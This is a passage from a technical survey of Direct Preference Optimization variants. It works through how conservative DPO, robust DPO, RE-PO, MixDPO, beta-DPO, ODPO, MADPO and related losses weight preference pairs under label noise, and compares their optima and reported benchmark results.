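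The weight stays positive as long as epsilon is below one half. Even when g is only 0.08, the label is still weak evidence for the preference it records, so the pair still pushes the model slightly in the labelled direction. If the label is wrong, other pairs have to correct the error through the model parameters they share.

The discount also depends on how accurate the model's predictions are. At the start of training, p is 0.5 and g is 0.9 for every pair, so no pair is more suspect than another. Later, a strongly negative margin may mean that the label is wrong or that the model has not yet learned this kind of comparison. The likelihood does not distinguish these cases, so a model with a systematic error discounts the correct labels that would fix the error.

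### Conservative and robust DPO

Two better-known methods assume the same random reversals but weight pairs quite differently. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, uses the loss

−(1 − epsilon) log p − epsilon log(1 − p)

This is label smoothing, a standard technique in classification. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale:

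[−(1 − epsilon) log p + epsilon log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2 epsilon)

According to the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, developers can choose either loss and set epsilon from 0 to 0.5. The default is 0.

All of these weights have the form beta(t − p), where t replaces the label. The table again uses an epsilon of 0.1 and lists the weights divided by beta.

| Loss | t | p = 0.05 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
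|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 1 − epsilon = 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO | (1 − epsilon)/(1 − 2 epsilon) = 1.125 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Noise likelihood | g, which varies | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

In conservative and robust DPO, t is the same for every pair, so the weight keeps rising as p falls. Conservative DPO averages the losses for the two possible true preferences, weighting them by the prior probabilities 1 − epsilon and epsilon. The noise likelihood averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which introduces the posterior g. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the conservative loss as an upper bound on the noise likelihood's loss.

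The robust DPO loss, averaged over random label reversals, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Suppose A is always truly better than B and the model already gives this preference a probability of 0.95. Nine labels in ten favour A, each with a weight of 0.175, and the tenth favours B with a weight of 1.075. The average push towards A is 0.9 × 0.175 − 0.1 × 1.075 = 0.05, the same as DPO would apply to a clean label. Ordinary DPO on the noisy labels gives −0.05, and conservative DPO gives −0.13. The correct pairs need extra weight to offset the reversed one, which pushes harder in the wrong direction than under DPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge.

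The methods also have different optima. If the true preference probability q is 0.9 and epsilon is 0.1, 82% of the recorded labels favour the better response. With many labels, DPO's best policy predicts 0.82. Conservative DPO predicts 0.76, because smoothing moves the probability further towards one half than the noise already has. Robust DPO and the noise likelihood both recover 0.9. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise the noise likelihood as biased because its average value differs from that of the clean DPO loss, but the policy that minimises it is still correct.

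The methods rank differently when a pair has only one label. The best margin is infinite under DPO and the noise likelihood, while under conservative DPO it is 22 nats at a beta of 0.1, where p = 0.9. Robust DPO's loss has no lower bound. Its weight never drops below 0.0125 at that beta, so it keeps widening the margin at a steady rate until training stops, like the unlikelihood baseline that degenerated in the original DPO experiments.

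Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews, using GPT-2-large, 10,000 training pairs with 40% of the labels reversed, and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. It was 0.88 for DPO on noisy labels and 0.83 for conservative DPO. On Anthropic's dialogues, with Llama-2-7b and an assumed epsilon of 0.1, robust DPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%.

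Robust DPO therefore worked where the noise was random, but these experiments did not include the noise likelihood, so they cannot show which treatment of misranked pairs is better. According to the theory in the same paper, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2 epsilon)² times as much data to reach a given accuracy as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as much at an epsilon of 0.1 and 25 times as much at 0.4.

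### Inferring which labels are correct

Developers rarely know epsilon. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate it during training by expectation–maximisation, a method that alternates between inferring hidden facts and refitting the model. Each annotator k has a reliability eta_k, the probability that one of their labels is correct. One step computes g for every pair, with eta_k in place of 1 − epsilon. The next trains the policy on the loss

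−g log p − (1 − g) log(1 − p)

with g held fixed, and moves each annotator's reliability towards the average g of their labels.

The gradient of this loss has the weight beta(g − p), so RE-PO applied to DPO follows the noise likelihood with a separate, learned epsilon for each annotator. For a pair with p = 0.05 and a label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.99, g is 0.84 and the weight divided by beta is 0.79. This ratio falls to 0.27 at a reliability of 0.9 and to 0.02 at 0.6.

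Cao and colleagues write that the loss reverses the direction of training for labels with low g. Their algorithm recomputes g from the current policy for each batch, so the reversal can happen only if the annotator's estimated reliability is below one half. If it is above one half, g exceeds p and the pair still pushes the policy in the labelled direction, even if only weakly.

They prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's predictions match the true preference probabilities and are not all one half. At the start of training, every prediction is one half, so every g equals the annotator's current reliability and averaging changes nothing. An overtrained policy that memorises every label has p near 1 everywhere, so g is also near 1 and the estimated noise falls to almost zero. When each pair has one label, the method can find errors only while the model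 is generalising from other pairs.

In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback prompts. These datasets do not identify annotators, so the experiments used one reliability value for all labels. The figures are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Model | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28.5 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 35.5 |
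| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.8 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 44.1 |

On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human annotators, RE-PO raised the Mistral model's score from 28.8 to 31.8 and the Llama model's from 36.7 to 41.1.

The 7-point gain for Mistral depends on the settings. It came with a starting reliability of 0.9, and starting at 0.99 or 0.75 reduced the score to about 31. Changing how quickly the reliability estimate updates had a similar effect. A gain of two or three points is a safer estimate, but even that did not appear in an outside comparison. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tested several robust methods with one fixed recipe on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. On average, RE-PO won 49.2% of comparisons against DPO, where 50% means no difference, and robust DPO won 55.5%. The judge was an open reward model, and most results came from single runs.

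Their own method, PLC-DPO, averaged 60.5%. It divides each pair's weight among three states: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is a tie. It assigns these shares from the pair's reward margin after subtracting the recent average margin and dividing by the standard deviation. Cho and colleagues say that the shares are not calibrated probabilities. The subtraction is one reason, because it can give a label a low share even when the model agrees with it. Suppose the average margin is 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a pair has a margin of 0.2. The model agrees with this pair's label, with p = 0.55, but the margin is 1.6 standard deviations below the average. Leaving out ties, and with equal starting shares and a temperature of 1, the share for a correct label is 0.04. At full correction strength, the weight over beta is then 0.04 − 0.55 = −0.51, so training pushes against the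 label. The noise likelihood with an epsilon of 0.1 would give +0.37.

Reversing labels still seems to have helped. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average win rate on four benchmarks was 59.0% with the full method, 51.6% without the reversed state, and 53.4% when the method only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs. Cho and colleagues chose those benchmarks because the trend was clearest there, and on two others the full method lost to DPO. When they deliberately reversed 20% of the labels, a reversed pair received a larger share for the reversed state than an untouched pair did about 73% of the time. That is useful, but many correct labels still look wrong by this measure. Because the shares come from the policy, early mistakes can also reinforce themselves. The method therefore begins with ordinary DPO and applies corrections only later, most strongly where one state clearly dominates.

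### Preference strength that varies

A label that contradicts the model need not be an error. It may come from someone who barely distinguishes the two responses and could have chosen either. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model this by making beta a random variable. The idea comes from the mixed logit models with which economists describe travellers or shoppers who differ in their sensitivity to price. The loss averages the predicted probability over beta before taking the logarithm:

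loss = −log E[sigma(beta h)]

Differentiating gives the weight

E[beta p(1 − p)] / E[p]

where p = sigma(beta h) now depends on the beta drawn. This equals the average of DPO's weight beta(1 − p) over the posterior distribution of beta, given the label.

Suppose beta is 0.02 or 0.5 with equal probability. The table compares the resulting weights with those of DPO at the mean beta, 0.26.

| | h = −10 | h = 0 | h = +10 |
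|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability that beta is 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Weight with random beta | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| DPO weight at a beta of 0.26 | 0.242 | 0.13 | 0.018 |

At h = −10, a beta of 0.5 would make the recorded label very unlikely, so almost all the posterior probability is on the low beta, at which the choice is close to 50/50. The badly misranked pair then gets about a seventh of the weight of an undecided pair, whereas DPO would give it almost twice the weight of the undecided pair.

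A smooth distribution gives a gentler discount. Imai and colleagues derive one version from a Gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2 and a mean of 0.12. For a large negative margin h, the weight shrinks roughly as 2/|h|. At −100 nats it is about 0.017, compared with 0.12 for DPO with beta fixed at 0.12. An undecided pair has a weight of 0.06 under either loss.

MixDPO's formula reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. Imai and colleagues say that it reduces the influence of ambiguous preferences, but this is not true of pairs whose two responses the model scores equally. For those pairs, h = 0 and the weight is half the mean beta, as in DPO.

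They trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B on three datasets and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained models' answers to 425 prompts with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. PRISM contains judgments from more than 1,500 people about value-laden and controversial topics, and Community Alignment covers judgments that differ between cultures. The table gives each model's win rates in per cent, with Pythia first.

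| Dataset | DPO, beta 0.1 | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1 / 65.0 | 59.6 / 67.6 | 62.3 / 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | 35.9 / 70.7 | 41.2 / 70.8 | 47.6 / 67.5 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 69.3 / 71.6 | 71.7 / 73.8 | 58.2 / 54.9 |

MixDPO's most prominent result is an 11-point gain on PRISM. On Anthropic's dialogues, the Gamma version lost 11 points with Pythia and 17 with Llama, and both losses were statistically significant. The log-normal version never fell below DPO on this measure, but only its gain with Pythia on PRISM was significant. DPO's beta was fixed at 0.1, while MixDPO learned its distribution of beta, so part of the gain may reflect a better average beta.

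Imai and colleagues also interpret the learned variance of beta as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a dataset. The variance fell quickly on Anthropic's dialogues, which they take as a sign of more uniform preferences, but the mean fell there too. If every beta halves, the variance drops to a quarter, while the relative differences between people stay the same. The standard deviation divided by the mean would be a better measure, particularly since preference labels do not fix the scale of beta.

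### A prior over rewards

The models so far allow for surprising labels but not for how few labels there are. A prior over the reward difference, or equivalently over the preference probability, accounts for the number of labels. With a uniform prior, under which every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the posterior mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2) if k of n labels favour a response. The corresponding margins at a beta of 0.1 are as follows.

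| Labels in favour | Posterior mean | Target for h | DPO's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 6.9 nats | infinite |
| 3 of 4 | 0.67 | 6.9 nats | 11.0 nats |
| 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 24.0 nats | infinite |
| 750 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 11.0 nats | 11.0 nats |

Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this pull towards the prior. We can build the prior into a loss by expressing the prior as a distribution over the reward difference. A uniform distribution for the probability becomes the standard logistic distribution for the difference, with density p(1 − p). Adding −log[p(1 − p)] to the DPO loss for a single label gives −2 log p − log(1 − p), which is three times the conservative DPO loss with an epsilon of 1/3. The weight is proportional to beta(2/3 − p).

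Label smoothing is therefore a reasonable response to an uncertain reward, even though it is a poor correction for reversed labels. The matching epsilon for a pair with n labels is 1/(n + 2), so a pair that ten people judged needs much less smoothing than a pair with one label. Misranked pairs keep the largest weights, since a prior centred on equal rewards gives no reason to suspect a label.

Treating each pair separately exaggerates the uncertainty, because a language model has seen thousands of other comparisons that a prior should use. In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use outside knowledge to add prior estimates of the rewards to the training objective. This turns maximum likelihood into maximum a posteriori estimation, which looks for the most probable parameters given the prior and the data. They report consistent improvements to DPO and several of its variants without an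 additional hyperparameter. The method still produces a single policy, with no measure of how uncertain its rewards are.

Computing the exact posterior over all of a model's weights usually takes too much computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the classical Laplace approximation, which fits a quadratic curve to the loss around the best weights and treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred there. Uncertainty is smaller in directions where the loss curves more sharply. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier reward models that used this uncertainty to limit over-optimisation when a system generates several responses and picks the highest-scoring one. Its own model treats the reward as a random variable and updates it from a few example comparisons. These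 posteriors belong to separate reward models, so using them gives up some of DPO's simplicity.

Other researchers avoid priors and guard against the worst plausible case. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data will probably not remove the uncertainty about what people prefer, and makes DPO robust to errors in the preference probability. Guarding against the worst case gives a different target from the posterior mean. If the true probability could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is 0.6, while the mean is 0.75 if every value in that range is equally likely.

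*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the same caution to a family of plausible reward models by training the policy to do well even under the least favourable one. It performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) uses conformal prediction to build its range of plausible reward differences. This method sets the width so that, under suitable assumptions, the range contains the true value with a stated frequency.

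### How much another label would reveal

A developer with a limited budget also has to decide which pairs to have labelled. For this purpose, the relevant quantity is the expected information of a label, which in the Laplace approximation comes from the second derivative of the loss. For DPO this is

beta² p(1 − p)

The quantity beta²p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the first response wins, does not depend on which response actually wins, so a developer can compute it before anyone has judged the pair. It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as the model becomes more confident in its ranking, whether or not that ranking is correct. At a beta of 0.1, it is 0.0025 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0005 at p = 0.05 or 0.95.

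This number adds to the precision of the estimate, which is one divided by its variance. If our estimate of h has a standard deviation of 20 nats, its precision is 0.0025. One label on a pair with p = 0.5 doubles the precision and reduces the standard deviation to 14 nats. At p = 0.95, one label reduces it only to 18 nats.

Label noise removes a larger share of this information when the model is confident. With an epsilon of 0.1, a label loses 36% of its information at p = 0.5, which matches the factor of 1.6 in the data requirement for robust DPO. At p = 0.95, a label loses 75%, because most of the rare labels that contradict the model are mistakes.

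A confidently ranked pair has low expected information because an unexpected label is improbable. If such a label arrives and is correct, however, it calls for a large update. DPO's gradient weight describes that update, so expected information does not replace the weight. Averaging the square of the weight over the model's predicted label probabilities gives exactly beta² p(1 − p).

The formula also doesn't distinguish whether a model predicts 0.5 because the two responses are known to be equally good or because it has no idea which is better, and DPO treats both cases alike. If the reward difference is known to be zero, another label provides no information about it. If the true preference probability is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.95, the prediction is still 0.5, but one label provides 0.49 nats of information about which value is correct, out of a possible 0.69.

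## Ways to change the weight of a pair

DPO gives every pair the weight beta(1 − p), which depends only on the pair's reward margin. A developer may know that some labels are more reliable, that some preferences are stronger, or that the model would almost never produce some of the responses. Four simple changes to the loss can account for this knowledge. Two of them can have the same effect on the first gradient step but still lead to very different policies.

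### Four adjustments and their optima

A multiplier s scales a pair's whole loss. A pair-specific beta_i replaces the common beta. An offset m subtracts a fixed amount from the reward margin. A soft label t replaces the recorded winner with a probability that the chosen response is better. As before, q is the true probability that labellers prefer the chosen response.

| Adjustment | Loss | Weight | Best margin h |
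|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | −log sigma(beta h) | beta(1 − p) | logit(q)/beta |
| Multiplier s | −s log sigma(beta h) | s beta(1 − p) | logit(q)/beta |
| Pair-specific beta_i | −log sigma(beta_i h) | beta_i sigma(−beta_i h) | logit(q)/beta_i |
| Offset m | −log sigma(beta h − m) | beta sigma(m − beta h) | (logit(q) + m)/beta |
| Soft label t | −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p) | beta(t − p) | logit(t)/beta |

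With beta at 0.1 and q at 0.75, the formulas give these values.

| Adjustment | Weight at h = 0 | Best margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 11.0 |
| s = 2 | 0.100 | 11.0 |
| beta_i = 0.2 | 0.100 | 5.5 |
| m = 1 | 0.073 | 21.0 |
| t = 0.9 | 0.040 | 22.0 |

Doubling the multiplier and doubling beta both double the first step, but doubling beta also halves the best margin. A multiplier changes the pair's weight in the loss but not the model's best estimate of the preference. An offset raises that estimate by m reward units. A soft label t sets the estimate directly, so q drops out of the formula. If t equals q, one soft label gives the same gradient as hard labels give on average.

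The formulas for the multiplier and the offset assume that the adjustment depends on the pair, not on which response the labeller chose. If labels for A over B have a multiplier s_1 and labels for B over A have s_2, the best reward margin shifts by log(s_1/s_2). An offset has to change sign when the label is reversed. If it always favours the recorded winner, labels for B partly cancel it, and the best margin in the example is 17.8 nats instead of 21.0.

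For a pair with a single label, the margin that minimizes the loss is infinite under every adjustment except a soft label below 1. The other adjustments still affect how large each margin grows before training stops. For instance, an offset of m delays the decline in a pair's weight until the margin is m/beta nats larger.

A multiplier also changes the final policy when pairs compete for the same parameters, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two pairs and so gives them the same p, although their true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. With equal multipliers, the best shared p is 0.6. Tripling the first pair's multiplier raises it to 0.75, and at a beta of 0.1 the shared margin grows from 4.1 to 11.0 nats.

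Many methods compute the adjustment from the policy during training, so the weight depends on whether gradients pass through the calculation. Suppose the multiplier is p, which is similar to the factor in FocalPO. If the code treats it as a constant, the weight is beta p(1 − p), which is always positive. If gradients pass through it, the loss becomes −p log p and the weight becomes beta p(1 − p)(1 + log p). This weight is negative whenever p is below 0.37, because training can then lower the loss by shrinking the multiplier. At p = 0.2, the weight divided by beta is 0.16 in the first case and −0.10 in the second. Programmers prevent this with a stop-gradient operation, which uses the multiplier's current value but ignores its derivative.

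### A beta for each prompt or for each pair

DPO's derivation survives if beta varies between prompts. The KL-penalised objective is a separate problem for each prompt, so each can have its own penalty, beta(x). Solving for the reward as before gives

r(x,y) = beta(x) log[pi_r(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)] + beta(x) log Z(x)

The last term is still the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels. For example, a developer could keep the policy closer to the reference model on medical questions than on requests for poems.

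The DPO derivation fails if beta varies between pairs with the same prompt, because the same response can then have a different implicit reward in each pair. Suppose responses A, B and C have log-ratios of 4, 2 and 0, and beta is 0.1 for A against B and for B against C, but 0.5 for A against C. A's implicit reward is 0.4 against B and 2.0 against C. The predicted log-odds are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 2.0 for A over C, but under the Bradley–Terry model the last figure must be the sum of the other two, which is 0.4.

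Another reading avoids the contradiction by keeping the reward at 0.1 times the log-ratio for every response and treating beta_i/0.1 as the reliability of the comparison. Under this reading, the labellers who compared A with C had a fifth as much random error as the others. When labellers are more precise, the same level of agreement implies a smaller difference in reward, so a larger beta_i brings the best margin closer to zero.

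### Beta-DPO

The best-known method that varies beta is beta-DPO. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) motivate it with an experiment on two versions of Anthropic's dialogues. The original pairs, which they call low-gap, contain two fairly similar responses. For the high-gap version, they kept the chosen responses and replaced the rejected ones with output from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. When they raised beta from 0.1 to 0.5 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, its win rate against the dataset's chosen responses fell from 42% to 33% on low-gap data. On high-gap data, it rose with beta.

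They therefore increase beta with the reward margin:

beta_i = [1 + alpha(M_i − M_0)] beta_0

beta_0 is the base value, usually 0.1, and M_i = beta_0 h is the pair's current reward margin. M_0 is a running average of these margins, and alpha sets how strongly beta_i responds to the margin. The table shows the weights when alpha is 0.5 and M_0 is 1, with no gradient passing through beta_i.

| M_i | beta_i | Weight with beta_i | DPO weight |
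|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.05 | −0.013 | 0.088 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.007 | 0.012 |

Wu and colleagues describe a low beta as an assertive update and a high beta as a cautious one. This is true of the best margin but not of the first step. Their rule also reduces the weight of misranked pairs the most. When a pair's margin M_i falls more than 1/alpha below M_0, beta_i becomes negative and the pair pushes the model away from its label. The margin then falls further, which makes beta_i more negative.

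Pairs with conflicting labels have a related problem, because reversing a label also reverses the sign of M_i. With alpha at 0.5 and M_0 at 0, labels for B over A get a negative beta once the reward margin in A's favour exceeds 2. Beyond that point, both sets of labels widen A's lead. If 75% of labellers prefer A, training reaches that point, and the best margin is no longer finite.

In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) also criticises the rule for producing negative values of beta. The published algorithm sets no lower limit on beta, but one set of results suggests that the code does. Wu and colleagues tried replacing the running average with constants, including 10. Every margin is zero at the start, so without a limit beta would begin at (1 − 10 alpha) beta_0, which is negative for every non-zero alpha they tested (0.2 to 2.0). A negative beta would have taught the model the reverse of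 each label, but the run's win rate was 56.75%, well above that of plain DPO.

The final method computes one beta for each batch, not for each pair, by replacing M_i with the batch's average margin. Suppose margins have a standard deviation of 2 and alpha is 0.6. With per-pair betas, about a fifth of pairs would receive a negative beta because their margins lie more than 1/alpha below the average. The average margin of a batch of 64 pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so the batch's beta is practically never negative.

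Beta-DPO also filters each batch. It draws 80% of the pairs at random, favouring those with margins near M_0. A pair's chance of being drawn follows a normal curve centred on M_0, so in any one draw a pair three standard deviations away is about 1% as likely to be picked as one at M_0. In effect, the filter multiplies each pair's weight by 0 or 1, removing both badly misranked and very well-learned pairs. Wu and colleagues regard both as outliers, the first because the label may be wrong and the second because the model has little left to learn from the pair.

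GPT-4 judged the trained models on Anthropic's dialogues, and the table shows their win rates in per cent.

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.19 | 51.51 |
| Batch-level beta only | 27.15 | 55.19 |
| Filtering only | 29.03 | 53.42 |
| Beta-DPO (both) | 30.18 | 57.07 |

At 1.4 billion parameters, the full method raised the win rate from 42.78% to 48.67%. Filtering helped the smallest model more, and the batch-level beta helped the largest more. In a separate test of filters, discarding the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients worked better than discarding the 20% with the smallest. Wu and colleagues suspect that many of the discarded pairs had reversed labels, which is consistent with how the noise likelihood gives little weight to badly misranked pairs.

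The paper compares the pair-level and batch-level rules on mixtures of high-gap and low-gap data. With 10% high-gap pairs, DPO scored 50.17, the pair-level rule 49.18 and the batch-level rule 57.68. With 40%, the scores were 29.15, 16.82 and 34.92. The paper attributes the pair-level rule's poor results to outliers that receive extreme betas. The high-gap data also widened the spread of margins, so under the formula more pairs would cross the point where beta turns negative. If the code puts a floor on beta, those pairs would drop out of training instead.

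The policy's changing margins cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues applied both rules to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but took the margins from a separate, fixed reward model. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 53.70 with neither rule, 49.05 with the pair-level rule and 54.86 with the batch-level rule.

The batch-level gain of 3.7 points at 2.8 billion parameters is harder to explain, because in the example above beta would typically vary by only about 15% from batch to batch, and all pairs in a batch would still share it. The runs with a constant M_0 scored between 53.19 and 56.75 with no clear trend, so differences of two or three points may be noise. In addition, the baseline in the mixtures was DPO at a fixed beta, although the first experiment had shown that high-gap data needs a larger beta.

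Setting beta separately for each pair can work with a different rule. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation* checks for each pair whether a slightly smaller or larger beta would make the model more confident in its preference, and adjusts beta accordingly. It estimates this from outputs the policy and the reference model have already produced. The paper reports significant improvements over DPO on general chatbot benchmarks, which suggests that the problem was Wu and colleagues' linear rule, not adjusting beta for each pair.

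### Offsets for stronger preferences

Ordinary DPO treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the offset to tell them apart. They give the example of a toxic response, which an annotator would reject far more firmly than a merely clumsy one. Their method, ODPO, sets

m = alpha f(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response)

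where f is an increasing function and alpha controls the size of the offset. The scores can come from a classifier or from human ratings.

An offset shifts the curve that relates a pair's weight to its reward margin, rather than multiplying the gradient. With an offset of 2 and a beta of 0.1, a pair starts with a weight of 0.088, compared with 0.05 in standard DPO. Its weight falls to 0.05 when its reward margin reaches 2.

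Amini and colleagues justify the shift using the random errors in perceived reward in the Bradley–Terry model. In DPO, sigma(beta h) is the chance that the chosen response's reward is higher than the rejected response's once these errors are included. ODPO maximises the chance that it is higher by more than m, which is sigma(beta h − m).

If f leaves the score difference unchanged, the offset adds alpha times each response's score to the reward. The best policy is then proportional to pi_ref exp((r + alpha × score)/beta), where r is the reward that the labels imply, and a single reward still explains every pair. If f is nonlinear, the offsets for A against B and B against C may not add up to the offset for A against C, so the method has the same inconsistency as a pair-specific beta.

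The offset also causes some double counting. If the scores equal the true rewards and there are many labels, the labels already reflect the reward differences, so the best margin becomes (1 + alpha) times DPO's, as if beta had been smaller. The offset adds the most information when each pair has one label, since a single label doesn't show how strong the preference is.

For this reason, a fair test has to compare ODPO with DPO over a range of KL divergences. Amini and colleagues did so with GPT-2-large on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the scores. Among the runs that no other run beat on both reward and divergence, ODPO accounted for all of them with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% with 7,500. In a similar task on avoiding toxic text, ODPO's share was 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and 57% with 10,000. ODPO also had a higher average win rate than DPO on summaries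 with human quality ratings. These results support using score differences when they are available, though sentiment and toxicity classifiers give much cleaner scores than human raters do.

Several losses from earlier sections also contain an offset, written in different notation. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes ODPO and SimPO as one loss with a target margin, which SimPO keeps constant. Park and colleagues' length correction is an offset that is negative when the chosen response is longer. Cho's separate coefficient for the reference model is equivalent to an offset of (gamma − beta) log[pi_ref(y_w)/pi_ref(y_l)].

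For cases where scores are not available, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes using judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. The reward margin of the weaker preference becomes the offset for the stronger one. The method applies a stop-gradient to this offset because training could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking the weaker preference's margin instead of widening the stronger one's.

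### A reward model as the source of the weight

Rho proposes a multiplier that depends on a separate reward model. The method, MADPO, first trains the reward model on the same preference data and records its margin d for each pair. It then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

w(d) = sigma(c d)/sigma(d)

where c depends on the size of d. It is above 1 for pairs whose margin is smaller than a threshold tau and below 1 for pairs with larger margins. Labels that the reward model contradicts by tau or more have a multiplier of 1.

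The multiplier differs between a label and its reverse, so it changes the optimum. For a pair with a small margin, the reward model predicts that a fraction sigma(d) of labels will favour the chosen response. Multiplying this fraction by w(d) gives sigma(c d), and the same holds for the reversed labels. The average loss is therefore the soft-label loss with t = sigma(c d), and the best reward margin is c times d. With c = 4, the policy learns a weak preference as if it were four times as strong.

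The method looks different when the multiplier is calculated for individual labels. The table uses a maximum c of 4 and a tau of 7, as in one of Rho's experiments. It assumes a minimum c of 0 and a value of 1 for the parameter that sets how sharply c changes.

| Reward model's margin d | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| −10 | 1 |
| −5 | below 0.001 |
| −1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.66 |

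The method's largest effect is that it gives almost no weight to pairs whose labels conflict slightly or moderately with the reward model, while pairs whose labels conflict most strongly keep their full weight. Rho instead describes the method as amplifying hard pairs.

Rho introduced the limit at −tau because the multiplier would otherwise grow exponentially for strongly contradicted labels. This limit largely removes the intended damping of easy pairs at the optimum. The proposition that the best margin is c times d is stated for every pair but proved only for pairs below the threshold. For a pair with d = 10, the formula gives a target of 0.65, but with the limit, reversed labels keep their full weight and the true optimum is 9.6. Under the limit, damping can lower the best reward margin of any pair by at most log 2, or 0.69. A developer with a reward model could avoid this by using the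 soft label sigma(c d) directly, which gives a target of c times d for every pair and needs no limit.

Rho tested MADPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 97,712 training pairs. Gemini 3 Flash compared 1,000 pairs of summaries in both orders, and a summary won only if Gemini chose it both times. Across sampling temperatures, MADPO's wins minus its losses were 31–35% of comparisons against DPO and 2–11% against beta-DPO. This suggests that beta-DPO also did much better than DPO in an independent test.

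Rho then compared partial versions of the method against the model before preference training. Amplification alone gave net win rates of 80–83%, damping alone 48–52% and plain DPO 42–45%. The small gain from damping is consistent with its weak effect on the optimum. The study covers one task and one family of models, as Rho acknowledges, and it does not show whether the improvement came from amplifying the agreements or from reducing the weight of the contradictions to almost zero.

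### Multipliers from the policy's own probabilities

DPO's weight does not account for how improbable a pair's responses are. *WPO* (weighted preference optimization; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by multiplying each pair's loss by a measure of how likely the current policy is to generate both responses. The measure averages over tokens so that long responses are not penalised for their length. Pairs that resemble the policy's own output then dominate training, which brings a fixed dataset closer to one sampled from the current policy.

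WPO's multiplier is the same whichever response wins, so each pair's own optimum stays at logit(q)/beta if the code applies a stop-gradient to the multiplier. The weighting still changes which pairs have priority when they compete.

Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), derives its multipliers from a loss on the whole batch:

loss = −T log(average of p^(1/T) over the batch)

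T is a temperature and p is a pair's likelihood, so exponentiating the log-likelihood divided by T gives p^(1/T). Differentiating gives each pair a multiplier of p^(1/T) divided by its batch average. If T is 1 and a batch has four pairs with p values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the multipliers are 0.2, 1, 1 and 1.8. Multiplying by β(1 − p) gives final weights of 0.18β, 0.5β, 0.5β and 0.18β. The badly misranked pair gets the same weight as the well-learned one, which limits the damage if its label is reversed.

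This protection exaggerates preferences. Dr. DPO's multiplier is larger for labels that the model already predicts, so a label and its reverse have different multipliers. Over a large batch, the best reward margin is logit(q) × T/(T − 1) when T is above 1. When T is 2, this is twice DPO's margin. When T is 1, minimising the loss just maximises the average predicted probability, so even a 60–40 preference has an infinite best margin. As T grows, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

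Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjust the scale of each pair's reward difference. Applied to DPO, the loss is

−lambda_i log sigma(beta h/lambda_i) + (k − log 2) lambda_i

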